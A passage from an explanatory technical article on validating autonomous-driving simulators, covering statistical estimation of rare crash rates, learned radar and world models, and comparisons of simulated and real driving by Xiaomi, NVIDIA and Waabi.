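Feng and colleagues call their estimates "unbiased", meaning that the expected result is the same as in normal simulation with their traffic model. The model itself may not match real traffic. In the cut-in example, suppose drivers cut in closely in 1 of 1,000 runs in reality but only 1 of 10,000 in the model. The real crash rate is then 10 per million runs, but each simulated crash still has a weight of 0.0002.

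| Altered runs | Crashes | Estimated crashes per million normal runs | 95% confidence interval | Real crashes per million runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50 | 1.0 | 0.7 to 1.3 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 5,000 | 1.0 | 0.97 to 1.03 | 10 |

More runs narrow the confidence interval around the wrong number. Simulation without importance sampling would approach the same wrong number, but more slowly. The effect on the total depends on how many crashes have this cause. If other causes produce another 10 crashes per million runs and the model is right about them, the total estimate is 11 instead of 20.

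A developer who discovers the mistake may not have to repeat the simulation. Replacing 0.0001 with 0.001 in the weights changes the estimate to 10 per million, as long as the simulated cut-ins are realistic. The correction is easy if an engineer entered the frequency as a number, but harder in a learned model, where the frequency of a manoeuvre results from many small predictions and may not appear as a separate value.

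Finding the mistake requires data from outside the simulator, such as the crash records that NeuralNDE's developers used. Recorded driving can reveal that the model produces too few cut-ins if the recordings contain enough of them. But a fleet may record few or no examples of a manoeuvre that occurs once in ten million miles, so a tenfold error in its simulated frequency could go unnoticed.

### Blind spots shared by the policy and the simulator

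A policy and a simulator can have the same gap, as in the earlier example of a closure sign that neither has learned. Suppose the policy can't handle 10 of 100 kinds of hazard. If the simulator lacks 10 kinds chosen independently, it will on average lack one of the policy's 10, so tests can still reveal the other nine. If developers trained both on the same recordings, and those recordings contain none of the policy's 10 hazards, the simulator may lack all of them too. Tests would then reveal none of the 10, and the policy would appear safe.

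The evidence on how often this happens is indirect. Learned video models generate too few collisions because their training recordings contain so few, so a gap in the data can become a gap in the simulator. A policy trained on the same recordings also has few collision examples, but it doesn't necessarily fail in those situations, because it may have learned to brake for anything in its path.

In theory, though, training the simulator and the driving policy on the same recordings can make the simulator more accurate in ordinary driving. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a version of the error bound with two parts, the learned model's error on its own data and the difference between the policy under test and the drivers who produced the data. A policy trained to imitate those drivers behaves much as they do, so the second part is small.

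However, the first part is an average over the recorded data, so rare hazards barely affect it. If cyclists riding against traffic appear in one of ten million recorded steps and the model gets every such step wrong, the average error rises by only 0.0000001, even though those steps could account for most of the policy's crashes. The bound also grows with the length of the rollout. For this reason, according to the survey, some researchers limit learned models to fewer than ten steps, which is less than a second of driving at ten steps a second.

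NVIDIA's comparison of OmniDreams and NuRec included a policy built from OmniDreams, but it also can't show whether the policy and OmniDreams have the same gaps, because NVIDIA did not test them against known failures on the road.

A more direct experiment would remove one kind of event from a set of recordings, for example every cyclist riding against traffic. Researchers could train a policy and a simulator on the rest, and train a second simulator on the full set. They would then replay the removed events to find where the policy fails, and count how many of those failures each simulator reveals. The difference between the two counts would measure how many failures the first simulator misses because its training data has the same gap as the policy's.

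Engineers who build both parts by hand can have the same problem. If a team assumes that nobody drives the wrong way on a motorway, it may leave wrong-way drivers out of both the planner's rules and the test scenarios. The junction tests by Wang and colleagues are a mild example from the failure-search studies. The ego vehicle and the other car both followed the IDM, so the ego vehicle never met a driver who used a different rule. Wang and colleagues varied one of the other car's parameters, but this does not produce a driver who looks away or misjudges a gap.

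Engineers can also think of hazards that nobody has recorded, such as the wall across the road in Fail2Drive, while recordings contain behaviour that no engineer thought to include. Testing is therefore more independent when a learned policy is run in scenarios written by people who did not select its training data, or when a hand-written planner is run in traffic learned from recordings that the planner's developers have not studied.

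The two kinds of gap also require different checks. An outside reviewer can read a hand-built scenario catalogue and ask why it contains no wrong-way drivers. The developer of a learned simulator can count how often an event appears in the recordings, but only if someone thinks to look for that event.

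## Testing when no high-fidelity simulator exists

Sometimes no existing simulator is accurate enough for the test a developer needs. The physics of a sensor may take too long to compute. The vehicle may have to drive in a city whose roads and driving habits nobody has modelled. A supplier may sell a component, such as a radar unit with built-in detection software, without revealing how it works. Or the team may be too small to build a simulator. In all these cases, the developer can still record what happens and fit a model to the recordings, but the model depends on what the recordings contain.

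### Why radar is hard to simulate

A car's radar sends out radio waves and measures their echoes. The delay of an echo gives the distance to an object, and the change in its frequency gives the speed at which the object approaches or recedes. Radar works in darkness and snowfall, when cameras struggle. Ngo (2023), in *A Methodology for Validation of a Radar Simulation for Virtual Testing*, gives the standard formula for the power of an echo:

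P_r = P_t · G² · λ² · σ / ((4π)³ · R⁴ · L)

Here P_t is the transmitted power, G the antenna gain, λ the wavelength, R the distance and L the losses, for example from rain. The radar cross-section σ describes how strongly the object reflects the signal, which depends on its size, shape and material. The echo is 16 times weaker at twice the distance.

The formula is easy to apply to one object in empty space, but a street is full of reflecting surfaces. A wave can bounce off a guardrail on its way back from a car, so the radar reports a ghost object where there is nothing. Waves can also pass under one vehicle and reveal another behind it, which a simulator will miss if it stops every ray at the first bumper. Other radars cause interference, and the surroundings add unwanted echoes.

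Echoes from different parts of the same car also reinforce or cancel each other. At 77 GHz, a common frequency for car radar, the wavelength is about 3.9 millimetres. Because the wave travels out and back, moving one reflecting point by a millimetre can turn two echoes that reinforce into two that cancel, and no 3D model of a street is that precise. According to Ngo, engineers understand many radar effects and can model them, but a detailed simulation needs enormous computing power.

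Ngo, who worked with the car supplier Bosch, built three radar models. One behaves like an ideal sensor, one traces the paths of the radar waves, and one learns the characteristics of radar detections from real measurements. The learned model also suits a radar unit whose software is secret, because training it requires only the unit's outputs and the true positions of the objects around it.

In 2023, there was no generally accepted way to validate any of these models. One difficulty is that the millimetre effects can make two real scans of almost the same scene differ, so a simulated scan can be realistic without matching the recorded one point by point. Engineers have to compare broader properties, such as the number and spread of detections, and it isn't obvious which properties matter. They can also run object-tracking software on real and simulated scans and compare the results, but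 a model that works for one tracker may not work for another. Ngo combined both kinds of comparison.

Ngo also trained a neural network to distinguish real radar data from simulated data, and used its confidence that a simulated scan was real as a measure of realism. Once trained, the network can score a simulated scan without a real one for comparison, but the score means little for kinds of scenes missing from its training data. Another of Ngo's methods may be more useful for a small team. It runs the simulation with many different settings for the radar effects and measures which effects most influence the output of the software under test. The team can then model those effects in detail and simplify the rest.

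### Building a learned substitute

Suppose a company wants to test emergency braking on delivery vans in one town, and the vans use a radar unit whose software is secret. It could build and use a learned radar model as follows:

1. Record drives in all the conditions in which the vans will work, with the same radar unit, mounting position and software version. A company that can convert dashcam videos into its own sensor data, as Waymo can, may add rare events this way. On a closed track, a test driver can also brake late on purpose, which ordinary drivers rarely do.
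2. Fit the model to predict what the radar will report, given the true positions of nearby objects. Satellite receivers on the other test vehicles can supply those positions. The model should produce a range of possible scans, including missed detections.
3. Test the model on entire drives that it has not seen. Holding back random frames isn't enough, because a van at 15 m/s moves only 1.5 metres between frames at ten frames a second, so the model would already have seen nearly identical scenes.
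4. Declare the validity envelope, for example speeds up to 50 km/h, no snow, rollouts of up to ten seconds and one version of the radar software. The company should do this before it searches for failures. Otherwise it may be tempted to exclude conditions in which the vans did badly.
5. Search for failures inside the envelope. A failure outside it may be worth investigating, but the model gives little evidence about how the van would really behave there.
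6. Repeat a sample of the results on a track. The sample should include runs that were safe in simulation, because repeating only the crashes can't reveal missed failures.

If the supplier updates the radar software, the company has to check the model again, even if nothing else about the van has changed. If the company adds the track results to the training data, it needs new drives for the next test, because the model will have been trained on the old ones.

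### What recordings can show about missing events

Rare events missing from the training drives are usually missing from the drives held back for testing too. If an event never occurs in n independent trials, its probability per trial could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. This is the rule of three, the general form of the calculation for death-free miles.

| Length of recording without the event | The event could still happen as often as |
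|---|---|
| 51 minutes | Once every 17 minutes |
| 100 hours | Once every 33 hours |
| 1,200 hours | Once every 400 hours |
| 10,000 hours | Once every 3,300 hours |

A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day drives 10,000 hours daily. An event missing from 1,200 hours of recordings could happen to that fleet 25 times a day.

Recording the event once shows the developer that it exists but gives little evidence of how often it happens. The true rate could be anywhere from about one-fortieth of the observed rate to 5.6 times as high. The rule also holds only if the recordings are a fair sample of the driving in question. A hundred hours recorded on one ring road in a dry week provide almost no evidence about snow or other roads.

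### Recording traffic where accidents happen

Recording more ordinary driving is an inefficient way to capture rare events, so the German research project AVEAS looks for places where they are more common. *An Approach to Systematic Data Acquisition and Data-Driven Simulation* (Eisemann, Fehling-Kaschek et al., 2024) describes how the project searches accident databases and police records for places where the same type of accident happens repeatedly. Crashes are rare even there, so the researchers mainly try to record near misses.

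No single recording method is sufficient, so they combine several:

| Source | Advantage | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Car with lidar and cameras | Works from parking areas to motorways | Cannot record in very bad conditions |
| Lidar on a roadside pole | Can record for weeks | Does not capture colours or vehicle lights |
| Camera on a light aircraft | Covers the largest area | Misses small road users and cannot work at night or in fog |
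| Accident reconstructions | Cover real crashes | Give only approximate paths for selected accidents |

The researchers convert all the data into one format, which also records measurement uncertainty and areas the sensors could not see. Each method produces its own map, because small position errors from separate sources can add up to the width of a lane. A simulator might then place two cars side by side when one was following the other.

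Eisemann and colleagues define a near miss as a situation in which chance, more than anyone's controlled behaviour, prevented an accident. This definition makes it possible to check a traffic model. If the simulator repeats a near miss many times with realistic random variations, the resulting crashes should match the accident statistics. The check would be valuable because it compares the model with real crashes, but the researchers had not yet carried it out.

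The researchers tested the fitting method on aerial images of a German motorway, which captured 178 cars and 33 trucks in about two minutes. From these, they estimated the average and spread of drivers' preferred speeds for use in the traffic simulator PTV Vissim. They repeated the fit from 100 random starting points and mostly got the same result, with average preferred speeds of 131 km/h for cars and 89 km/h for trucks.

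The method is therefore fairly stable, but the sample is far too small for a safety test. By the rule of three, a habit that none of the 211 drivers showed could still occur in 1.4% of drivers, which would be 28 of the 2,000 vehicles simulated each hour.

Preferred speeds are also not enough to make close encounters realistic. When the researchers varied the ten parameters of Vissim's car-following rule, only two clearly affected how close cars came to a collision: the preferred time gap to the car ahead and the moment at which a driver starts to slow down for a slower vehicle. The researchers had not yet fitted either parameter to recordings.

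Eisemann and colleagues call their results a proof of concept. They expect that collecting enough data for driverless vehicles in complex traffic will take a long-term international effort. A model fitted in Europe may also be inaccurate in China, because driving habits differ between regions.

### A local simulator from one drive

A team can avoid some of this work by adapting a world model that another company has trained. In *Beyond the Benchmark*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) from Toyota and the University of North Texas did this to test whether a publicly released driving planner would work on a different vehicle in a different city. They recorded one ordinary 51-minute, 13.2-kilometre drive through a city centre and divided the route by street block, so that they could adapt the planner on some streets and test it on others.

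The test consisted of 90 events of four seconds each. NVIDIA's OmniDreams generated the front camera's images as the planner drove, while the other road users repeated their recorded movements. The released planner had already failed an open-loop test in half of the events, so the failure rates below are not estimates for ordinary driving.

| Version of the planner | Open-loop score | Events completed in simulation | Events with an at-fault collision |
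|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 0.698 | 82.2% | 4.4% |
| Trained to imitate the local driver | 0.784 | 84.4% | 7.8% |
| Then trained to raise its open-loop score | 0.809 | 78.1% | 12.2% |
| Imitation followed by training on repeated replanning | 0.785 | 95.2% | 1.9% |

The version with the best open-loop score had the most collisions. Zhu and colleagues traced this to its plans, which started on average 0.70 m/s faster than the car's current speed. Because the planner replans every 0.53 seconds, the car keeps speeding up. Open-loop scoring barely penalizes this fault. When the researchers made the start of recorded human drives 1 m/s faster, the average score changed by less than 0.001.

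They also checked whether the simulator caused failures. A car that followed the recorded human path completed all 90 events. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the other road users also repeated their recorded movements and the real drive had no incidents. The team had also used apparent mistakes by the human driver to find and correct errors in the map and vehicle tracks. The result therefore shows that the map and tracks are consistent, but not that the images are realistic.

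To test the images, the researchers gave the planner real frames and simulated versions of them. The endpoints of its four-second plans differed by a median of 0.15 metres, and it made the same go-or-stop decision on 99.0% of frames. This is good evidence for views along the recorded route, though the median doesn't show how large the worst differences were. The planner also makes about eight plans in each event, so if 1% of its decisions differed independently, about 8% of events would contain at least one different decision. Most of these might not affect the outcome, but the simulator is too uncertain to rank planners that differ by only one or two events.

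A team without a world model can try a faster test from the same study, which keeps the recorded images and updates only the car's position and speed according to the plan. A run takes 0.9 seconds instead of 17. In two comparisons between planners, this test ranked the same planner higher as the world model did in 73% and 69% of the events where the planners' outcomes differed. The open-loop score did so in only 43% and 49%, no better than guessing. The test works only while the car stays close to the recorded drive, because the images don't change when the car departs from it.

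By the rule of three, a type of event that is missing from 13.2 kilometres of recordings could still occur as often as once every 4.4 kilometres. The simulator can help a team find faults in a planner before it drives in the area, but it can't show that the planner is safe there.

### Precedents from aviation

Aviation engineers have used recorded traffic in simulations since the 1980s to test collision avoidance systems, which tell pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers later built models of such encounters from nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. They used Bayesian networks, which represent how the probability of one quantity depends on others. For example, aircraft at higher altitudes tend to fly faster. One network generates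 the starting situation, and another generates the changes in each aircraft's motion.

Engineers simulate many encounters between aircraft and count near mid-air collisions, which *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (2022) defines as two aircraft coming within 50 metres vertically and 100 metres horizontally at the same time. When too little data exists for a new type of aircraft, engineers have to rely on expert knowledge, and flight tests remain essential. This simulation method is harder to apply to driving because a junction may contain dozens of road users, while most encounters in the air involve two aircraft and can be described with a few numbers.

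A learned model can also replace a camera. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) tested a neural network that steers an aircraft along a runway using camera images. They trained an image generator on 10,000 pictures from a flight simulator. The generator's inputs are the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading and two numbers that represent other variation, such as which part of a painted dash is visible.

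The researchers joined the generator to the steering network, so the combined network took four numbers as input and produced a steering angle. They divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verification program calculated the range of steering angles that the generator's images could cause, then used that range to find every cell the aircraft could reach next. If the aircraft starts on the runway and points within 10 degrees of straight ahead, it is guaranteed to be near the centre within 16 seconds.

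The guarantee covers every starting point in the range, unlike a set of simulated runs, but it applies only to images that the generator can produce. The researchers therefore measured how far each training image was from the closest image the generator could make. This measurement would not reveal a hazard missing from the training images, such as a vehicle on the runway. The images were also very simple. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) notes that the researchers reduced colour images of 200 by 360 pixels to greyscale images of 8 by 16.

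The two extra numbers also have no clear physical meaning, and nobody knows what range to allow for them. Geng, Zhou and colleagues removed them in *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems* (2025), so that each state produces exactly one image. To measure how far the model departs from the system it represents, they ran both from the same starting points and recorded the largest difference in each pair of runs. With 99 pairs, for example, the 95th-smallest difference is a limit that a new pair will stay within with at least 95% probability, provided its starting point comes from the same distribution. Adding this limit to the model's predictions as a margin of error gives a guarantee for the original system.

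The margin can make the guarantee almost useless. In a task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, the share of truly successful starting regions that the method could certify fell from 85% to 13%, because small errors grow quickly. In a task with a car on a hill, it fell only from 96% to 94%. Both were standard computer exercises, so even the "real" system was a simulation. In a later version of the paper, Geng and colleagues claim guarantees only for the model and leave extending them to the real system for future work.

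Producing one image per state also leaves out changes in light and weather. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, represent this variation with physical quantities such as lighting, each with a stated range. On a simulated emergency-braking task with colour images, their method gave a conclusive result for over 80% of the possible starting conditions. They note that a guarantee holds for the real system only to the extent that the model is faithful to it.

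### Simple models, test tracks and supervised driving

A developer can often answer part of the safety question without a learned model:

| Method | Most useful for | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Simple physics model | Calculating distances and reaction times | Cannot show what a sensor will detect |
| Test track | Repeating dangerous situations with real sensors and brakes | Few runs, in artificial surroundings |
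| Supervised road driving | Finding situations that nobody planned | Cannot safely provoke dangerous events |

These methods work best together. Suppose the delivery company wants to know whether its van will stop for a stationary car. At 20 m/s, full braking at 8 m/s² takes 25 metres. If the system needs half a second to react, the van travels another 10 metres before braking. The radar therefore has to detect the car at least 35 metres away. The company can measure the radar's detection range on a track, without simulating radio waves.

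The track test still needs enough runs. Thirty approaches without a missed detection are consistent with a miss rate of about 10%, and showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 approaches without a miss. At the pace of the Apollo tests at GoMentum Station, about 25 runs in half a day, 300 runs would take six days. The result would also apply only to the type of car, weather and surroundings tested. A learned radar model becomes more attractive when the company needs to test hundreds of such combinations.

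Supervised road driving exposes the van to real surroundings, including guardrails and other radars that a track may lack. Ngo lists its main drawbacks as high cost, the risk of collision and the need for a deployment-ready system. If the safety driver brakes, the company can't be certain whether the van would have stopped by itself. It can reduce this problem by running the software without letting it control the van and recording when it would have braked. The company can also test the learned radar model on data from these drives, as long as it doesn't train the model on the same data.

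## Measuring how well simulated results match real driving

A simulator may match reality in one respect but not in another. Four kinds of agreement matter for validation, and each use of a simulator depends on a different one.

| Kind of agreement | How a developer can measure it | Use that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Images look alike | Compare pixels, or overall scores such as FVD | None directly, but it helps to locate rendering faults |
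| The policy reacts alike | Compare its plans or paths in the same situation | Finding failures |
| Software versions rank alike | Drive several versions in both worlds | Choosing between versions |
| Failure rates match | Count failures over enough driving in both worlds | Estimating a crash rate |

Searching for failures in simulation is useful only if the policy reacts as it would on the road. A ranking of policy versions can still be correct despite simulator errors if those errors affect all versions equally. For example, if every version fails ten times as often in the simulator as on the road, the ranking is correct, but the estimated crash rate is ten times too high. A safety case may need several kinds of agreement between simulated and real results, depending on the claims it must support.

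Failure rates in simulation and on the road can also match even when the failures have different causes. In *Simulator realism*, Raquel Urtasun (2025), who runs the self-driving truck company Waabi, describes a vehicle that brakes hard in simulation because it falsely detects pedestrians in crowded scenes, and on the road because it falsely detects pieces of tyre on a highway. If both happened equally often, the rates would match, but engineers could fix the simulated fault and still have the real one.

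Failure rates are the hardest of the four to check. Measuring a rate to within 20% requires observing about 100 failures. At the human rate of one reported crash per 500,000 miles, that would take 50 million miles of real driving with one software version, roughly what Waymo's whole fleet covers in three months.

Researchers therefore tend to measure something easier. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 235 studies of how simulation differs from reality. In these studies, 107 comparisons covered sensor data or perception, 96 covered driving behaviour, and only 34 covered safety outcomes such as collision rates. Just three studies measured all of these as well as vehicle dynamics. Lambertenghi and colleagues want researchers to run matching tests in simulation and in reality and publish the full table of passes and failures,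 as Fremont and colleagues did on a small scale at GoMentum Station.

### Realistic images and realistic reactions

An image error changes a safety verdict only if it changes the policy's behaviour in a way that affects whether the run ends in failure. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that improving the images may not change the policy's behaviour, while a small timing error can reverse a verdict when the policy is close to its braking limit.

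Vista shows that a model can score well on image quality and still make poor predictions. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison test, it showed only 9% of real collisions. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) lists Vista's FVD as 89.4, the lowest, and therefore best, of five results for short videos. The others range from 94.8 to 340.8, but most of them are for six cameras, which is a harder task.

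Lambertenghi and Stocco (2024), in *Assessing Quality Metrics for Neural Reality Gap Input Mitigation in Autonomous Driving*, compared 13 image scores with how driving software behaved. They used two neural networks to make simulated images look more like photographs, then gave the results to vehicle detectors and lane-keeping networks. The scores did not consistently match the software's behavior. Retraining a score for each task made it a better guide, which suggests that a score suited to one policy may not suit another.

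*WorldLens* (Liang, Kong and colleagues, 2025) compared driving world models on 24 measures and found that none was best on all of them. Models with convincing textures often violated physics, and planners crashed or drifted off the road in almost every model. *ZYT-World* describes its image scores as diagnostic and says they cannot replace testing a policy in closed loop.

A more direct check is to give a policy both real images and simulated versions of them, as Zhu and colleagues did when they compared its go-or-stop decisions. The result depends heavily on the planner and the measure. *RealEngine* (2025), which describes a reconstruction-based simulator, reports a difference of only about 1% between a planner's NAVSIM scores on real and simulated images. *DecoupleGS* (2026) tested RealEngine and three other simulators with a different planner, UniAD, and found larger differences:

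| Images given to UniAD | Average error of the planned path | Minimum time to collision |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.76 m | 3.5 s |
| DecoupleGS | 0.82 m | 3.3 s |
| HUGSIM | 0.94 m | 2.8 s |
| OASim | 1.02 m | 2.9 s |
| RealEngine | 1.15 m | 2.4 s |

With RealEngine's images, UniAD's average error was 51% higher than with real ones. RealEngine's own figure covers only scenes with a NAVSIM score above zero. NAVSIM gives zero to a plan that hits another vehicle or leaves the road, so the comparison left out the cases that matter most for safety. The DecoupleGS test compares average errors, which can hide differences between plans. If UniAD steered half a metre too far left with real images and half a metre too far right with simulated ones, its average error would be the same. Comparing the two plans directly would reveal the difference.

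Closed-loop scores are hard to interpret without a real drive for comparison. Both *DecoupleGS* and *WorldLens* treat a higher planner score as a sign of a better simulator. This penalises simulators that produce spurious failures, but it also rewards those that miss real ones, so a simulator in which other cars always gave way would score very well. Jannussi and colleagues avoided this problem in Munich by comparing simulated drives with real ones on the same street.

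### Xiaomi's comparison of six software versions

Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company that also makes cars, ran six versions of its driving policy in its world model and in real vehicles to test whether they ranked the same in both. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* reports that the rankings match, with correlations of −0.88 for hazardous lane changes and −0.84 for late braking. Roboticists use a similar measure, which *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) calls the sim-to-real correlation coefficient.

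The correlation of −0.88 is probably negative because one number is a score for which higher is better and the other counts mistakes. A version with a high simulator score would then make few hazardous lane changes on the road. Xiaomi does not define the two quantities, but this reading fits its statement about the rankings. If both numbers counted hazardous lane changes, the negative correlation would mean that the simulator ranked the versions roughly backwards.

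Six versions are too few to measure a correlation precisely. Fisher's transformation converts a correlation r into a number z whose random error depends almost entirely on the number of versions, n:

z = ½ · ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)),  standard error of z = 1 / √(n − 3)

Ignoring the sign, r = 0.88 gives z = 1.376. With six versions, the standard error is 0.577, so the 95% interval for z is

1.376 ± 1.96 × 0.577 = 0.244 to 2.508

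Converting both ends back into correlations gives the first row of this table:

| Behaviour | Reported correlation | 95% interval for its magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous lane changes | −0.88 | 0.24 to 0.99 |
| Late braking | −0.84 | 0.09 to 0.98 |

The simulator could therefore be an excellent guide to real driving or a very poor one. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that a straight-line relationship explains. At the lower ends of the intervals, the simulator results would explain only about 6% of the real differences in lane changes and 1% of those in braking. With 20 versions and the same correlation of 0.88, the interval would be narrower, from 0.72 to 0.95.

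If all six versions really came in the same order, that is stronger evidence than the intervals suggest, because there are 720 possible orders. But later versions of a policy are usually better, so the order may have been easy to predict, as it probably was for the policies with fewer cameras in NVIDIA's OmniDreams test. Xiaomi also presents the two behaviours as examples. If it measured others, the correlations for those could be lower.

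Xiaomi concludes that its simulator is "highly reproducible", but a correlation with real driving does not measure that. Measuring reproducibility would require running the same test several times and comparing the results, and Xiaomi does not report how many runs each version had. The correlations also don't show whether late braking is as frequent in the simulator as on the road.

### Sim2Val combines real and simulated drives

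A developer can also use a simulator to make real measurements more precise, without assuming that the simulator is accurate. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, do this with a statistical method called control variates:

1. Drive the policy through n real scenes and record a measure F in each, such as the distance to the nearest vehicle.
2. Simulate the same scenes with the same policy and record the simulated measure G.
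3. Simulate k additional recorded scenes and record the measure again, here written G′. The policy does not have to drive these scenes on the road.
4. Combine the results to estimate the real average:

estimate = (1/n) × Σᵢ (Fᵢ − βGᵢ) + (1/k) × Σⱼ βG′ⱼ

This is the same as

estimate = average F + β × (average G′ − average G)

If the real drives took place at unusually quiet junctions, the simulated vehicles in those scenes will also have more space than in the additional scenes, so the formula lowers the real average. A constant simulator error has no effect. If every simulated distance is 5 metres too long, both simulated averages rise by 5 metres and their difference stays the same.

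The number β determines the size of the correction. Luo and colleagues calculate it from how closely F and G vary together. If they are unrelated, β is zero and the estimate is simply the real average. With the best β, the variance of the estimate, which measures its random error, is

variance = (Var(F) / n) × (1 − ρ² × k / (k + n))

where ρ is the correlation between F and G.

Luo and colleagues, most of whom work at NVIDIA, compared an end-to-end policy's drives on real roads with simulated ones. The simulator, which NVIDIA later identified as AlpaSim, reconstructed recorded scenes. For junctions, they had 138 real drives with matching simulations and another 781 simulated drives. The correlation between real and simulated distances to the nearest vehicle was 0.995.

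| Result for junctions | Real drives only | Real and simulated drives |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated average distance | 10.56 m | 9.59 m |
| Variance of the estimate | 1.0374 | 0.1776 |
| 95% interval | 8.6 to 12.6 m | 8.8 to 10.4 m |

Without simulation, the variance is inversely proportional to the number of real drives. Reaching the lower variance would therefore take

138 × 1.0374 / 0.1776 ≈ 806

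real drives, or 807 by the researchers' calculation. Using the rounded correlation of 0.995 in the variance formula gives a slightly higher figure of about 870. Even a perfect simulator could not have raised it above 919, the total number of scenes, because a simulated drive in a new scene is never worth more than a real one.

This is a large saving, but the road test measured distance to another vehicle and position in the lane, not crashes. Distance is probably easy to predict because it depends heavily on how busy the junction is, so the correlation could be high even if the simulator got the policy's finer reactions wrong. Every simulation also began with two seconds of recorded driving and then ran for only eight seconds in closed loop, so the result does not show how well the simulator predicts longer drives or situations that nobody recorded.

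The method is much less useful for rare events. If none of the 138 real drives ends in a crash, F is zero in all of them, so there is no correlation to measure. By the rule of three, the real crash rate could still be as high as about 2% per drive, however many crashes the simulator produces.

Near misses are more common than crashes, but they may also be harder to predict than average distances. In a separate test with nuPlan, Luo and colleagues used open-loop results, which are easier to obtain, to improve estimates of closed-loop ones. One measure was how often the time to collision fell below one second. At junctions, the correlation between open-loop and closed-loop results on this measure was only about 0.43. With that correlation in the road test, 138 real drives combined with simulation would have given an estimate as precise as about 164 real drives alone.

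The correlation also affects how a developer should divide a budget between real and simulated drives. If a real drive costs 100 times as much as a simulated one, the researchers' cost formula gives about 99 additional simulated drives for each real one when ρ is 0.995, but only about four when ρ is 0.43.

A developer can sometimes raise a low correlation between simulated and real results by training a small neural network to predict the real measure from the simulated one and facts about the scene. For a four-legged robot, this raised the correlation from 0.07 to 0.62. The variance of the final estimate fell by only about 6%, partly because the researchers could not reuse the 50 training pairs in that estimate.

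The additional simulated scenes must also be typical of the driving the developer wants to measure. If they came mainly from busy junctions, the formula would underestimate the distance. Luo and colleagues note that developers often collect more data from interesting or dangerous situations, which violates this assumption. Their method also estimates only averages, so a policy with a safe average distance could still come dangerously close in a few scenes.

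### Waabi's 99.7% realism score

Waabi compares the paths that its trucks take in simulation and on the road. In March 2025, it announced that its simulator, Waabi World, had achieved 99.7% realism. Urtasun gives the formula as

realism score = (1 − average relative distance) × 100

The figure comes from recorded drives on public highways. Waabi recreates a moment from a drive in its simulator, including the surrounding vehicles and the weather, and has the same software release drive from that point. It measures how far the simulated truck's path departs from the real one. TTNews' *Waabi Says Virtual Robotrucks Give Real-World Results* reports that the company uses many thousands of snippets of about 20 seconds each.

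*Mixed reality testing pushes the boundaries of AV safety* describes a separate Waabi project that adds simulated road users to the live sensor data of a real truck on a track. The truck responds as if they were there, so engineers can test its real computer and brakes in dangerous situations without endangering anyone.

Comparing simulated and real paths is a good test of whether the policy reacts similarly in both settings, because it covers the whole system. Errors in the simulated images, traffic, gear changes or computer delays can all make the truck drive differently. Comparing each simulated drive with its real counterpart also avoids relying on totals, which can match even when their causes differ.

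But even a high percentage can allow an important difference between simulated and real driving. Urtasun explained the score to TTNews as an error of no more than 10 centimetres for every 30 metres of driving. A truck at 30 m/s covers 600 metres in 20 seconds. If the error kept growing at that rate, it would reach 2 metres, enough to put the truck partly in the next lane.

A score of this kind also gives no special weight to collisions. Suppose a real truck brakes over 300 metres and stops half a metre behind a broken-down car, while the simulated truck stops a metre later and hits it. The two paths never differ by more than 1 metre, so a score relative to the distance driven would be about 99.7% or higher, even though the simulator produced a spurious failure.

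Urtasun's post shows five examples of routine manoeuvres, such as changing lanes for a slower truck or taking an exit, with scores from 99.0% to 99.8%. The post does not break the results down by situation, so the average could be high because most highway driving is easy to predict. It also does not report how often a test ended in failure in simulation but not on the road, or the reverse.

Because the same software drove both the real and simulated trucks, the simulated truck usually stayed close to the recorded drive. Testing a new release that brakes earlier or changes lanes elsewhere would depend more on simulated reactions that Waabi could not compare with the recording. Urtasun calls the score "irrefutable evidence" that the simulator faithfully reproduces real driving, but these comparisons do not support so strong a claim. Jamie Shotton, chief scientist at the driverless-car company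 Wayve, told TTNews that the match was a strong result but that its significance was unclear without technical details.

### Applying the methods to different simulators

These methods need matching real and simulated drives to different degrees, so the type of simulator affects how much work they take.

| Method | Hand-built world | Reconstructed drive | Generated world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare images or the policy's plans | Needs a copy of a real street | Easy with recorded frames left out of the fit | Possible only where a recording exists |
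| Rank software versions | Needs real tests of each version | Needs real tests of each version | Needs real tests of each version |
| Sim2Val | Needs copied scenes or matching categories | Easy for recorded scenes | Possible if rollouts start from recorded scenes |
| Compare driven paths | Needs copied roads, traffic and weather | Easy for recorded drives | Possible if rollouts start from recorded drives |

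Ranking is the simplest method to use with different simulators because a developer needs only the final results. Most of the cost comes from driving enough versions of the system on real roads. The simulated and real tests should cover the same mix of situations, but they don't have to match scene by scene.

For a hand-built simulator, most of the work is copying real scenes. Luo and colleagues suggest that developers could match categories of scenes instead, for example by pairing the policy's real performance in a city at night with its average performance in simulated night scenes. This requires less modelling, but it loses the differences between individual scenes, so the correlation may be lower. Errors revealed by a comparison are easier to correct in a hand-built simulator because its parameters are explicit.

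A reconstruction already contains the recorded scene, so developers can automate the pairing of simulated and real drives. This can lead them to test only small departures from recorded drives, where reconstructions are most accurate.

A generated world can also start from a recorded scene, and Urtasun notes that path comparisons work for simulators that generate sensor data directly. The developer has to check that the model was not trained on the drives used for the comparison. The developer should also repeat each rollout with different starting noise, because one close match does not show how much the generated traffic varies.

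If the model invents the whole scene, there is no real drive to compare it with. A developer can stage some of these scenes, such as an unusual obstacle in the road, on a track and compare the policy's reactions there with those in simulation. For a tornado or a large flood, the developer would have to wait for a real recording that the model has not trained on, have the model generate the event from the recording's first moments, and compare the result with the rest of the recording.

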